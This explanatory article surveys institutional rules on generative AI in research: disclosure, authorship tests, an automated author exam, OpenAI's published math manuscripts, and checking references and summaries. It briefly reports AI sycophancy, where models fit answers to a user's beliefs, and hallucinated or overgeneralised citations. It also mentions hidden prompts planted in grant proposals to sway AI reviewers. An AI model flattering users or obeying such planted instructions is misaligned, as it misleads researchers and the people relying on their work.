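# Rules on AI use in research: human contribution, checking of outputs, and their reach into AI safety work

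## What are these rules, and whom do they bind?

Rules on AI use in research are the policies, guidelines and contract terms that govern how researchers may work with generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, code, images or data in response to instructions. Universities, funders and publishers wrote most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly all of them call for people to supply the intellectual substance of the research, take responsibility for it, and check what the AI produces. Some are conditions of a job or a grant, while others are advice that a researcher can ignore without formal penalty.

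### One request, several rules

Suppose a clinical researcher at the University of Oxford asks an AI agent for a literature review, a script to analyse patient data and a first draft of the paper. An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. It may therefore search the web, open files and run code in response to a single instruction, before the researcher looks at anything.

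The first rule applies to what the researcher uploads, before the agent writes anything. If the agent runs on a company's servers, giving it the patient file discloses personal data to that company. Under the University of Oxford's *Policy for using generative AI in research*, researchers should upload personal data only when they can guarantee its confidentiality, and an upload made for research needs ethics approval. Uploading journal articles may breach copyright unless an exception, such as the one for non-commercial research, covers the use.

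Oxford classes having AI write a literature review as "substantive use", its term for AI use that shapes the research itself, as opposed to polishing the English or formatting the document. It calls for researchers to declare such use. The University of Melbourne, in Australia, discourages its researchers from having generative AI write literature reviews at all, and recommends the tools only for suggesting readings or shaping searches.

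The script also counts as substantive use. Melbourne accepts AI help with coding as long as the researcher checks the output. It also takes the view that copyright does not protect AI-generated code, so such code cannot make up a substantive part of anything the researcher wants to license.

The journal's rules apply once the researcher drafts the paper. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, explain that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require every manuscript they publish to include an AI disclosure statement naming the tools and the tasks. The editors also forbid reviewers to use AI on the manuscript, so the researcher's choice of journal also affects what reviewers may do with the paper.

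A researcher who works with a chatbot reaches these points one at a time and can stop at each. An agent can pass several of them on one instruction, so the researcher has to decide about the patient file before giving that instruction.

### Why the outputs need checking

The best-known failing is hallucination, which is output that is plausible but false, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. The third version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (May 2026) includes a less obvious form, in which the paper exists and its title is right but the AI-generated summary of it is wrong. Checking that a paper exists is therefore not enough to catch every hallucination. *Embracing AI with integrity* (2025), from the UK Research Integrity Office, an advisory body, adds that AI tools can cite retracted or low-quality work, and Melbourne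 notes that they can leave papers out. A missing paper is harder to notice than an invented one because nothing on the page prompts the reader to look for it.

Bias is a second reason. Skewed training data lead to skewed answers, which matters most in research on groups that the data represent badly. Models also tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who asks for evidence in favour of a hypothesis may get more agreement than the literature supports.

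Finally, the same prompt can produce different output on different occasions. Oxford adds that when a model runs on a company's servers, the company keeps replacing it with new versions, and nobody outside the company can archive the old ones. Repeating a prompt a year later may therefore test a different system. For this reason, Oxford prefers locally run or fully open models where they are good enough for the job.

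The Commission gives no error rates for these failings, and the study it cites for sycophancy, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, dates from 2023, several generations of models ago. Readers can use the list to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate how often a current model goes wrong.

### Six kinds of rule-maker

**Universities** have the most direct authority over researchers, because they employ them or award their degrees. Their rules are usually binding. Under the University of Melbourne's conduct policy, research personnel "must" document their use of AI tools, disclose it to collaborators and in publications, and obtain any approvals the tool requires. The university can treat unacknowledged AI text as a possible breach of the Australian national code on research conduct.

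**Funders** bind applicants and grant-holders through the terms of their grants, and reviewers through the terms of their invitations. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, issued *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) for its panel members and remote reviewers. Its title page calls the document "guidelines", but much of it consists of things that reviewers "may not" do, such as pasting a proposal into an online chatbot.

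**Integrity offices** have different powers in different countries. The US Office of Research Integrity has legal authority over misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service. The UK Research Integrity Office has no such authority, and it presents the suggestions in its guide as prompts for reflection rather than a checklist. The guide covers all kinds of AI and has five themes: breaches of law and of funders' or employers' conditions, ethics, the reliability of the research record, publication, and the effect on researchers' own creativity and critical thinking. It doesn't address deliberate wrongdoing, but it can still matter in a dispute because the office tells researchers that improper AI use may meet the definition of misconduct in the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, a national agreement that Oxford also supports.

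**Publishers** can refuse, correct or retract a paper. They have no authority over anyone's job, but their terms apply even to authors whom no university employs, including AI company staff who submit to journals.

**Repositories**, such as the preprint server arXiv, control what they host. **Conferences**, such as NeurIPS in machine learning, control their programmes and recruit reviewers. Both can set conditions that bind anyone who submits work. Machine learning researchers publish largely through preprints and conference papers, so repositories and conferences may matter more than any journal for much work on AI safety.

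One project can fall under several of these rules at once. The University of Rochester reminds its researchers that funders, publishers, suppliers and collaborators' institutions may all have their own policies. It gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation, which prohibit generative AI in peer review. In practice, researchers usually have to follow the strictest rule that applies at each stage.

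### The European guidelines and the Oxford policy

The most widely borrowed text is the *Living guidelines*, which the European Commission publishes as a document of the European Research Area Forum, where national governments, the Commission and research organisations meet. The Commission calls the guidelines non-binding and says that any specific legal or policy requirement takes precedence over them. It also says that they apply existing expectations about good research to a setting where AI is common, and do not create separate standards for AI-assisted research. The fourth version, of October 2026, has separate chapters of recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, followed by chapters on current developments and policy background.

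Four principles introduce the recommendations. Researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for the task; accountability stays with the users and their institutions; confidentiality is "non-negotiable"; and trust requires transparency and disclosure. The third version had started from reliability, honesty, respect and accountability, the more abstract values of the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity. The newer list is easier to act on and, unlike the older one, begins with whether to use AI at all.

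The third version makes six recommendations to researchers: remain responsible for the output, use AI transparently, protect sensitive material, respect the law, keep learning, and refrain from substantial AI use in activities that affect other people, such as peer review. It makes four recommendations to research organisations, including one to host AI tools that they govern themselves where possible. It makes five to funders, including a warning about hidden prompts, which are instructions that an applicant conceals in a proposal to sway any AI system that reads it.

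Advice of this kind becomes enforceable when an employer writes it into its conduct policy. The European Commission encourages research organisations to include the guidelines in their own rules, and some have done something close to that. South East Technological University in Ireland frames its *Core principles* around the European text, and New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, drew on it for its *Guidelines for the best-practice use of generative artificial intelligence in research*.

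Oxford's policy (version 1.1, September 2026) is an example of a university's own rules. It defines substantive use, sets out seven expectations, and describes the support the university offers and how the policy will be reviewed. It covers staff and students who do research, visitors and contractors who use Oxford's premises, facilities or money, and the professional staff who support them. It excludes research on generative AI itself and the training and fine-tuning of models, which is of some importance to AI safety researchers.

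Which uses the rules cover depends largely on how they define substantive use. Oxford includes analysing data, reviewing literature, searching for research gaps, forming aims and hypotheses, getting help with ideas, and generating code and synthetic data. The Commission's list of "substantial" uses overlaps heavily with Oxford's but does not name code, so an analysis script is clearly covered by Oxford's definition but only by interpretation under the Commission's. Purpose can also matter. Using AI to transcribe an interview is substantive if the researcher does it to save time, but Oxford makes an exception for people who face barriers to writing.

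The seven expectations cover responsibility for AI content, intellectual property, information security, declaration of use, reproducibility and robustness, training, and environmental impact. All seven come under the words "All users should", and "must" appears only once, where Oxford tells users to make their prompts and outputs available "if relevant". The policy is more binding than this mild wording suggests, because Oxford treats AI use as part of research conduct and reviews potential breaches under its ordinary integrity procedure.

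### What the texts have in common

The rules almost all agree that whoever puts their name to a work is responsible for all of it, including the parts a machine wrote and any mistakes a tool made. Melbourne applies this even to transcription software, so a researcher whose software garbles a quotation has misquoted the participant.

The same idea implies that an AI system cannot be an author, though institutions give slightly different reasons. The Commission ties authorship to agency and responsibility. Melbourne requires authors to consent to authorship and take responsibility for the work's accuracy. The UK Research Integrity Office adds the legal point that an AI tool cannot sign a publishing agreement. None of Oxford's seven expectations covers authorship; Oxford instead expects researchers to follow publishers' policies. A ban on listing ChatGPT as an author does not settle the harder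 question of what a human must contribute to count as one.

All these bodies also want researchers to disclose AI use, though their thresholds differ, and all want confidential material kept out of outside tools. The reasons for confidentiality are partly data protection law and partly concern about what AI companies do with the text they receive. Jackson and colleagues cite two recent disputes. A computational biologist who had long used Anthropic's Claude in his work questioned the basis of a discovery that Anthropic made with Claude, and a mathematician alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Both companies deny it, and neither case establishes that a leak occurred, but editors who promise authors confidentiality have reason to guard against one.

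None of the Commission's four principles mentions checking AI outputs, and neither do the headings of Oxford's seven expectations. Both treat checking mainly as part of a researcher's responsibility for the output. Melbourne more explicitly asks researchers to check outputs for correctness, accuracy, bias, completeness and relevance.

These bodies borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are right than a dozen separate judgments would be. Rochester took its three duties (data protection, verification and transparency) from a statement by Cornell University, Oxford drew on funders' policies, and the Commission used principles from KU Leuven in Belgium.

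### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Early guidance came from individual institutions. The German Research Foundation issued a statement in September 2023, and the University of Cape Town (2023) published a guideline the following month that listed fictitious references among the risks. The first version of the European guidelines followed in March 2024 (Bavarian Research Alliance, *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, 2024).

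The Commission finished the second version of its guidelines in April 2025, and the UK Research Integrity Office published its guide that June. The ERC issued its rules for reviewers in March 2026. The Commission published the third version of its guidelines on 8 May 2026, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the revision as limited and technical.

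The European Commission described the fourth in a notice of 16 October, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The Commission calls this update the most comprehensive so far, with new guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of proposals. It argues that oversight, accountability and reliability matter more as tools become more autonomous. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* explained its disclosure requirement on 16 November, and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial by *PLOS Medicine*'s staff editors, followed on 2 December.

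Revisions have become more frequent. The first three versions of the European guidelines came out thirteen months apart, and the fourth followed five months later. Oxford now reviews its policy every term. A researcher who planned a study in April 2026 and submitted it in November would have worked under three versions of the European guidelines.

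## What counts as a human intellectual contribution?

The rules change often, but nearly all still call for people to supply the intellectual substance of their research. Rule-makers rarely define that phrase, and they use it for three different demands: the person must have come up with the ideas (origin), answer for the work, including its mistakes (accountability), and be able to explain the work and defend it when questioned (understanding).

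The Oxford clinical researcher with the AI agent can meet some of these demands but not others. Suppose the agent proposes the hypothesis while reviewing the literature, and the researcher works out how to test it, checks the analysis line by line and signs the paper. She understands the work and answers for it, but the central idea was not hers. If she instead has the idea herself and signs the paper, but lets the agent choose a statistical model she can't follow, she couldn't tell a reader why she used that model. A colleague who had the idea and understood every step, but then left the project and refused to sign, would meet the demands for origin and understanding but not accountability.

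The three tests also differ in how easily an outsider can apply them. Judging origin requires knowing how the work came about, which is rarely clear from a finished manuscript. Accountability takes little more than a name and a signature, so it is easy to check but also easy to fake. An examiner can test understanding directly, but only by spending time with each author.

### Who supplied the ideas?

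The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, has an unusually strict rule on the origin of ideas. In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) said it would not consider an application to be the applicants' original ideas if the application, or any section of it, was "substantially developed by AI". The rule applies from the 25 September 2025 receipt date. NIH based it on the expectation, already in its grants policy, that institutions and their research teams propose original ideas. It accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application or in specific circumstances, but does not say which.

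The same notice limits each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH introduced it after finding that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The agency expected the limit to affect few people, because only a small percentage of applications came from investigators who averaged more than six a year.

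The cap is much easier to apply than the originality rule. NIH can count applications without knowing who or what wrote them, but to enforce the originality rule it has to infer from a text where the ideas came from. NIH plans to use the latest detection technology for this, but a detector can at best identify AI-generated wording. An investigator with an original idea could break the rule by letting a chatbot draft the background section, while one who writes up a chatbot's hypothesis by hand would probably go unnoticed.

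If NIH detects AI use after it has awarded a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct and, at the same time, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. The original notice left some doubt about whether reviewers would still see an application that failed the originality test. In May 2026, NIH restated the rule to say that it will not consider such applications. NIH still allows researchers to edit and polish text with AI where the relevant policies permit.

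Oxford, by contrast, counts forming hypotheses and getting help with ideas as substantive uses of AI, which researchers should declare but need not avoid. A researcher who develops a hypothesis with a chatbot and declares it has followed Oxford's policy. But if the chatbot then drafts much of an NIH application on that hypothesis, NIH may refuse to consider it. The difference probably comes partly from the institutions' roles. A funder has to choose between proposals before the research is done, so it must judge them mostly on their ideas. A university oversees the whole project, including the experiments that test a chatbot's hypothesis.

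Rules requiring human origin make more sense where readers want to know what a particular person thinks. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that the medical journal *JAMA* now bars AI from generating opinion pieces, letters to the editor and online comments, because these formats require "human-originated insight". The journal is more permissive about research papers. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), a *JAMA* editor explains that authors may use AI in research and manuscript preparation if they disclose it fully and verify the outputs.

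US intellectual property law also has tests for what a person contributed, based mainly on who originated the work or invention. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not normally give users enough control over the output to count as its authors, though they can claim what they write, select or arrange themselves. Under patent law, an inventor must have conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and permanent idea of it in their own mind, and another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that the inventor must be a human being. Inventors do not need to know why their inventions work. Neither copyright nor patent law protects a theorem or a scientific idea as such, so both are of limited use to a university deciding academic credit.

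Even an honest researcher may be unable to say where an idea came from. Yan and colleagues describe an audience member at a conference session who had consulted many AI models over roughly a hundred interactions to formulate a statistical model, and could no longer tell which had suggested what. Mark Glickman, the Harvard statistician who chaired the session, observed that repeated exchanges blur the line between an author's reasoning and the AI's help. This is a deeper problem for the origin test than dishonesty or poor detectors, because the test assumes a boundary that this way of working removes.

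### Who answers for the work?

Accountability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the history of an idea. The best-known version comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of data;
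2. drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approving the version for publication;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

ICMJE holds that a chatbot cannot be an author, however much it contributed, because authors must be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work and a chatbot cannot be. A model that designed a study and drafted the paper might meet the first two authorship criteria on a literal reading, but ICMJE would still exclude it. The reasoning is easier to accept when we consider what responsibility involves in practice. A journal can ask an author for the raw data years later, and a university can discipline an author who invented them, but neither can hold a chatbot to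 account in a comparable way.

The philosopher Neil Levy has challenged this argument by pointing out that in large collaborations, often nobody can answer for the whole paper (Mirończuk, 2026, *When disclosure rules are not enough*). A geneticist who prepared the samples may not know whether the statistician chose the right model. If that doesn't disqualify the geneticist, being unable to answer for the whole paper can't be enough to disqualify an AI system.

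Mirończuk develops an option that Levy himself considers: each contributor answers only for the claims in their own contribution, and a generative model can't do even that. Another reply is that ICMJE asks authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts and to make sure that questions get resolved, not to resolve every question themselves. The geneticist can't defend the statistical model but can find the person who chose it and insist on an answer. Levy's objection therefore applies to a stronger form of accountability than the one ICMJE uses.

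The ICMJE criteria can leave a paper with no author. Suppose AI conceives and designs a study, analyses existing data and interprets the results, and a scientist then reviews the draft critically, approves it and accepts accountability. The scientist meets three of the four criteria but arguably not the first, because ICMJE doesn't count general supervision as enough, and the AI cannot be an author either. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added in January 2026, still makes humans "ultimately responsible" for reviewing AI-generated content and ensuring its accuracy.

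ICMJE also leaves authors to decide who qualifies as an author, and tells editors not to arbitrate. The system therefore relies largely on signatures, and people can sign for work they don't understand.

### Who can explain it?

Mirończuk says that anyone who signs a work should have "authorial warrant", which he defines as a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the specific claims within their contribution. A practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning without citing the AI's output as sufficient justification. A researcher may truthfully say "the model recommended this method", but that gives no reason to think that the method suits the data.

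He then distinguishes routine from cognitive delegation to AI. Routine delegation covers formatting, language editing and mechanical searches, which don't normally affect the substance of anyone's judgment. In cognitive delegation, the researcher uses an AI output as a basis for deciding which hypothesis, method, source or interpretation to adopt. The same request can be either, depending on how the researcher uses the output. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the researcher assesses each one and searches elsewhere when completeness matters. It becomes cognitive if the researcher treats the model's list as the literature and relies on it to decide which studies count.

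Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation. He asks researchers to evaluate the result in a way that suits the task, such as checking a source, running a test or comparing alternatives, but they need not be able to produce it from scratch. His account is therefore much more tolerant than NIH's. Under it, a researcher may use a hypothesis that came entirely from a chatbot if they can explain why it deserved testing and what the results show about it.

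His article is a conceptual argument without measurements, and two parts of it need more support. He holds that a model can't have warrant because it can't understand, justify or defend claims, but current models can produce detailed defences of a paper on request. Philosophers dispute whether that counts as understanding, so the case for excluding AI seems safer on his other ground, that a model is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. He also doesn't say how deep a justification must go in general. Many competent scientists use statistical software whose algorithms they couldn't defend to a statistician.

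A laboratory can make the demand more concrete by requiring researchers to be able to explain, modify and reproduce any result they present, whether or not AI helped to produce it. A student can rehearse an explanation of an AI-written script, but will struggle to change how it handles missing data without knowing what each part does. Reproducing the result depends as much on good records as on understanding, because it requires the data, code and software versions. The rule responds to a problem that supervisors already report. At a session that Yan and colleagues describe, Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, said that postdoctoral researchers had brought him plausible AI output and couldn't explain it when he questioned them. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had seen the same with doctoral students.

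Supervisors can question people they know, but a conference with thousands of submissions can't easily question every author. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) propose an automated exam to do this. The name combines the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study, with the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. The exam measures what they call "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence in their part of a paper.

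The author first submits the manuscript with a statement of what they contributed. An AI model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the prototype) uses both to generate questions and a marking scheme for each. The author then answers the questions under supervision at a test centre, at a conference or at home. Finally, the system grades the answers and sends the institution a report with the scores, the responses and the reasons for any lost marks.

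The prototype asks four kinds of questions. The simplest are multiple-choice questions in which the author picks the version of a fact that matches the paper. The other three kinds need written answers. One asks why the author made a choice that the paper doesn't justify, such as presenting an experiment's scenarios in a fixed order. Another asks the author to explain a concept that the paper uses without explaining, and why it matters there. The last asks for a realistic condition under which the method or finding would fail, and the mechanism that would make it fail.

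Payan and colleagues tried this on 31 researchers from institutions in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students. Each researcher answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with fifteen minutes for each set. The team had emailed the unfamiliar paper the day before and did not reveal the purpose of the exam. The mean score was 49.7 out of 100 on people's own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. The AUC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The multiple-choice questions barely distinguished own papers from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of 0.595, since people could search the paper for the answer. Without those questions, the AUC rose to 0.934.

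An AUC of 0.90 is good for a prototype, but the exam's best false-positive rate was around 20%, so it classed about one in five genuine authors as non-authors. Payan and colleagues compare this favourably with peer review, where expert reviewers disagree about the relative ranking of papers between a quarter and a third of the time, but a disagreement over rankings is much less serious than a finding that someone doesn't understand their own work. If 10,000 authors took the exam and 500 of them didn't understand their papers, it would wrongly flag 1,900 of the other 9,500. Even if it also caught all 500, about four in five of the authors it flagged would understand their papers. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a poor result by itself as proof of a violation.

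The study's results are also hard to apply to real submissions. None of the papers was an AI-written manuscript that a participant had tried to pass off as their own. Someone who did that would have a strong motive to study for the exam, whereas the participants had little reason to study a stranger's paper. The system also tailored the own-paper questions to each author's contribution, but it wrote the questions on the unfamiliar paper as if the participant "did everything", which may have widened the gap between the scores.

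Individual results varied widely. One participant had an AI walk them through the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own work. Another prepared for five minutes on a paper close to their field and scored 50.6, almost the same as the 53.1 on their own work. The study found no significant difference in scores between unfamiliar papers inside and outside a participant's field (p = 0.437), but with only about fifteen people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

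Three junior participants scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. In some cases the exam seems to have found real gaps. Two participants did badly on background questions about their own papers and admitted that they had never fully understood the statistics they used, which shows that people could put their names to work they didn't fully understand even before AI made it easier. In other cases the marking was probably at fault. One participant protested that the marking scheme had rejected their account of something they had invented. Sixteen participants disagreed with some of the grading and only eight expressed agreement. Even so, 22 thought they would trust a conference or journal more if it used such an exam.

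A pass doesn't show that the author checked anything. Payan and colleagues treat the ability to verify as a precondition for verification, and point out that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data.

### A hard case: 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average,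 as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a human edited for readability.

The manuscripts fail the origin test because, by OpenAI's account, people chose the problems and selected the results, but the model produced the arguments. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, it argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work.

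Outsiders can't fully check this account. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The company did not publish the prompts, although its advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes. A prompt can contain only the problem or also the key idea, and the finished proof may look the same either way. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

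The model's results may also draw more on earlier mathematicians' work than a first reading suggests. Scientific American reported that Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was stunned by one of the August results until he examined it as he would a human's paper. He and some colleagues then found it less novel than they had first thought. Earlier mathematicians can therefore deserve credit for ideas in an argument that a model wrote.

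OpenAI does better on accountability. It took responsibility for the correctness of the August results while attributing the arguments to the model. In October it acknowledged that proofs that hadn't been checked by computer could contain errors, and promised to fix problems quickly, record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. It soon had to act on that promise. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. ICMJE's criteria weren't written for mathematics, but OpenAI's approach comes fairly close to the fourth, under which authors must see that questions about accuracy get resolved but don't have to be free of error. The main difference is that ICMJE wants identifiable people to accept that duty, while OpenAI made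 its promises as a company.

The manuscripts look weakest on understanding. Nobody has published evidence that any person could explain and defend all 722, and the sheer number makes it unlikely. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, which suggests that much of the understanding will have to come after publication. OpenAI has also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. According to Techno-Science, these cover about 42% of the main results. For these results, a Lean check can justify confidence that a proof is valid even if nobody understands it.

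Press reports differ on whether anyone independent has confirmed the work. Engadget says the advisory group confirmed the results, whereas International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. International Business Times's account fits better with OpenAI's warning about errors.

### Can authorship rules hold when AI does most of the work?

Journal editors had discussed a case like this two months earlier, in a panel on 2 August 2026 at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference of statisticians. Yan and colleagues published their account of the panel in October. An audience member asked how to assign credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but can't be listed as a co-author. Wang and Minge Xie, co-editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science*, accepted that AI may eventually supply a major share of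 an intellectual product and that current authorship rules don't provide for this. The panel did not resolve the question.

The editors also disagreed about how much AI help is acceptable now. Wang welcomed AI for language editing and for finding earlier work, but had reservations about using it to generate research ideas or a whole paper. Jun Yan, co-editor of the *Journal of Data Science*, would allow help with code, proofs and even ideas, because in his experience the human still leads the exchange. His co-editor would rather limit idea generation. Albert wanted authors to distinguish their own contribution from the AI's wherever the help was intellectual. The editors did agree that authors must identify what they contributed and be able to defend the research, a requirement that has more to do with understanding the work than with where the ideas came from.

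No one on the panel took the more radical position that journals should check results and disregard who or what produced them. The argument for it is that a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, and a patient who benefits from a drug trial has no stake in who thought of the trial. Xie came closest, arguing that journals can neither prevent AI use nor reliably police it and should judge the work on its merits, provided there is transparency and humans own the intellectual work.

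Much of what the other editors said works as a reply. Editors can't directly see whether a newly arrived manuscript is correct. Wang warned that an AI-generated proof can be confidently written and still contain an error that authors and reviewers both miss. An audience member suggested checking proofs in Lean, which Xie thought could be useful, but Albert wondered whether an AI checker might repeat the generator's mistake. His worry applies less to Lean itself, which checks steps mechanically, than to the translation of a theorem into Lean, where an AI system could formalise a slightly different statement from the one in the paper. The problem is worse for research that depends on data. No reader can tell from a manuscript alone whether a laboratory ran the experiment, so readers rely on someone who was there and who would suffer if the account turned out to be false.

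Journals also select for more than correctness. Xie described a submission with a disclosed AI-generated design and simulation that appeared complete but lacked depth. A computer check can't establish whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. Universities and funders also use publications to decide whom to hire and what to support, and a correct paper is poor evidence of a person's ability if that person couldn't have explained it.

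The objection therefore holds in fewer cases than its supporters might hope. If a theorem has a faithful formal proof, a reader who only wants to use the result has little reason to care who wrote it. But readers of a clinical trial or a survey still need an accountable person, and a committee reviewing a job application needs evidence of understanding. In all these cases, the origin of the work matters less than its correctness, accountability for it, or the understanding it shows, although origin still affects who deserves credit for an idea.

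Some panellists were willing to let journals experiment. Yan supported a journal with no restrictions on AI use. The discussion suggested that such a journal might serve more to select AI outputs that add to knowledge than to recognise authorship, but it would still need rules on responsibility, credit and ownership. Yulin Hswen of *JAMA* proposed a separate journal for work produced entirely by humans, which would bring back the origin test and the difficulty of enforcing it. Someone in the audience suggested having authors defend their papers in public discussion. Hswen and Albert liked this, though Glickman worried that it would count against people uneasy about public speaking.

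## Which AI outputs must be checked, and how thoroughly?

Most rules require researchers to check AI outputs but don't specify what checking involves. ICMJE holds people responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated content but doesn't give a method for ensuring it. The University of Liverpool's *University guidance on GenAI for research* lists "unverified AI outputs" in publications among the unacceptable uses of AI, but the university doesn't explain what counts as verification.

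Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves how much to check, who should do it and what to compare the output with. The last choice matters most, because verification means checking the output against something independent of it, such as the source, a test, a replication or an expert's own work. Someone who rereads an AI summary and finds it plausible has compared it only with their own expectations.

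A few texts are more specific. The University of Rochester's *Responsible use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2024) lists what to verify at each stage of a project. *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research*, an article from October 2025, says researchers should decide in advance how they will verify AI contributions, have at least one person do it, and report the criteria and procedures they used. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, gives the strictest advice, though it is one computational biologist's view and is not binding. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, propose stronger checks for riskier tasks.

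### References

The European Commission holds researchers responsible for checking all their references, and the University of Rochester asks them to verify that each one exists and is correctly attributed. The basic check is to look up the title, authors and year in a bibliographic database and see whether they belong to the same work.

Checking an AI-generated reference takes more than confirming that its link works. *Ten simple rules to leverage large language models for getting grants* (2024) describes a reference that ChatGPT invented, whose DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) led to a real paper on the development of a worm. The paid version of ChatGPT cited a real article on grant writing but gave it the DOI of a paper on brain cells.

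Software can look up references, but it makes errors. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used a program to search three databases for references that ten models had produced. The program scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted a score of 80 as confirmed. A reference with the right title and authors but the wrong year could therefore pass. The program also rejected some real works. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the program had classified as hallucinated, and it classified eight of them as real. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to search further before accusing anyone of inventing a source.

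A reference can also be real and correct in every detail but point to a retracted paper. The UK Research Integrity Office recommends the Retraction Watch Database for finding retractions and PubPeer, a site where researchers criticise published work, for finding problems that haven't led to a retraction.

### Summaries and claims

A database lookup can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim. To check that, someone has to open the paper, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to real papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

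Estimates of how often AI citations support their claims vary widely. *From Fluent to Verifiable* puts citation accuracy at 40–80% across research agents, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. Even at 94%, a review with 80 citations would contain about five that didn't support the text. The same paper reports that commercial models and research agents fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, so a benchmark that doesn't check whether sources exist will overstate their reliability.

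Rochester singles out effect sizes and statistical significance as claims to check against the original article. The scope of a claim needs checking too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. A finding about the older patients in one trial might become a finding about patients in general. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human-written ones. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rate may have changed. Readers can look for this error by comparing the population and conditions in the summary with those in the paper.

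Comparing passages one by one won't reveal a contrary study that the AI left out. Rochester tells researchers not to rely on generative AI to represent the range of work on a topic, so in practice they need to run a separate search. Automated tests don't yet cover the whole task either. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark traces a claim through its citation to the source passage and then checks whether the source is reliable.

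### Numbers and data analysis

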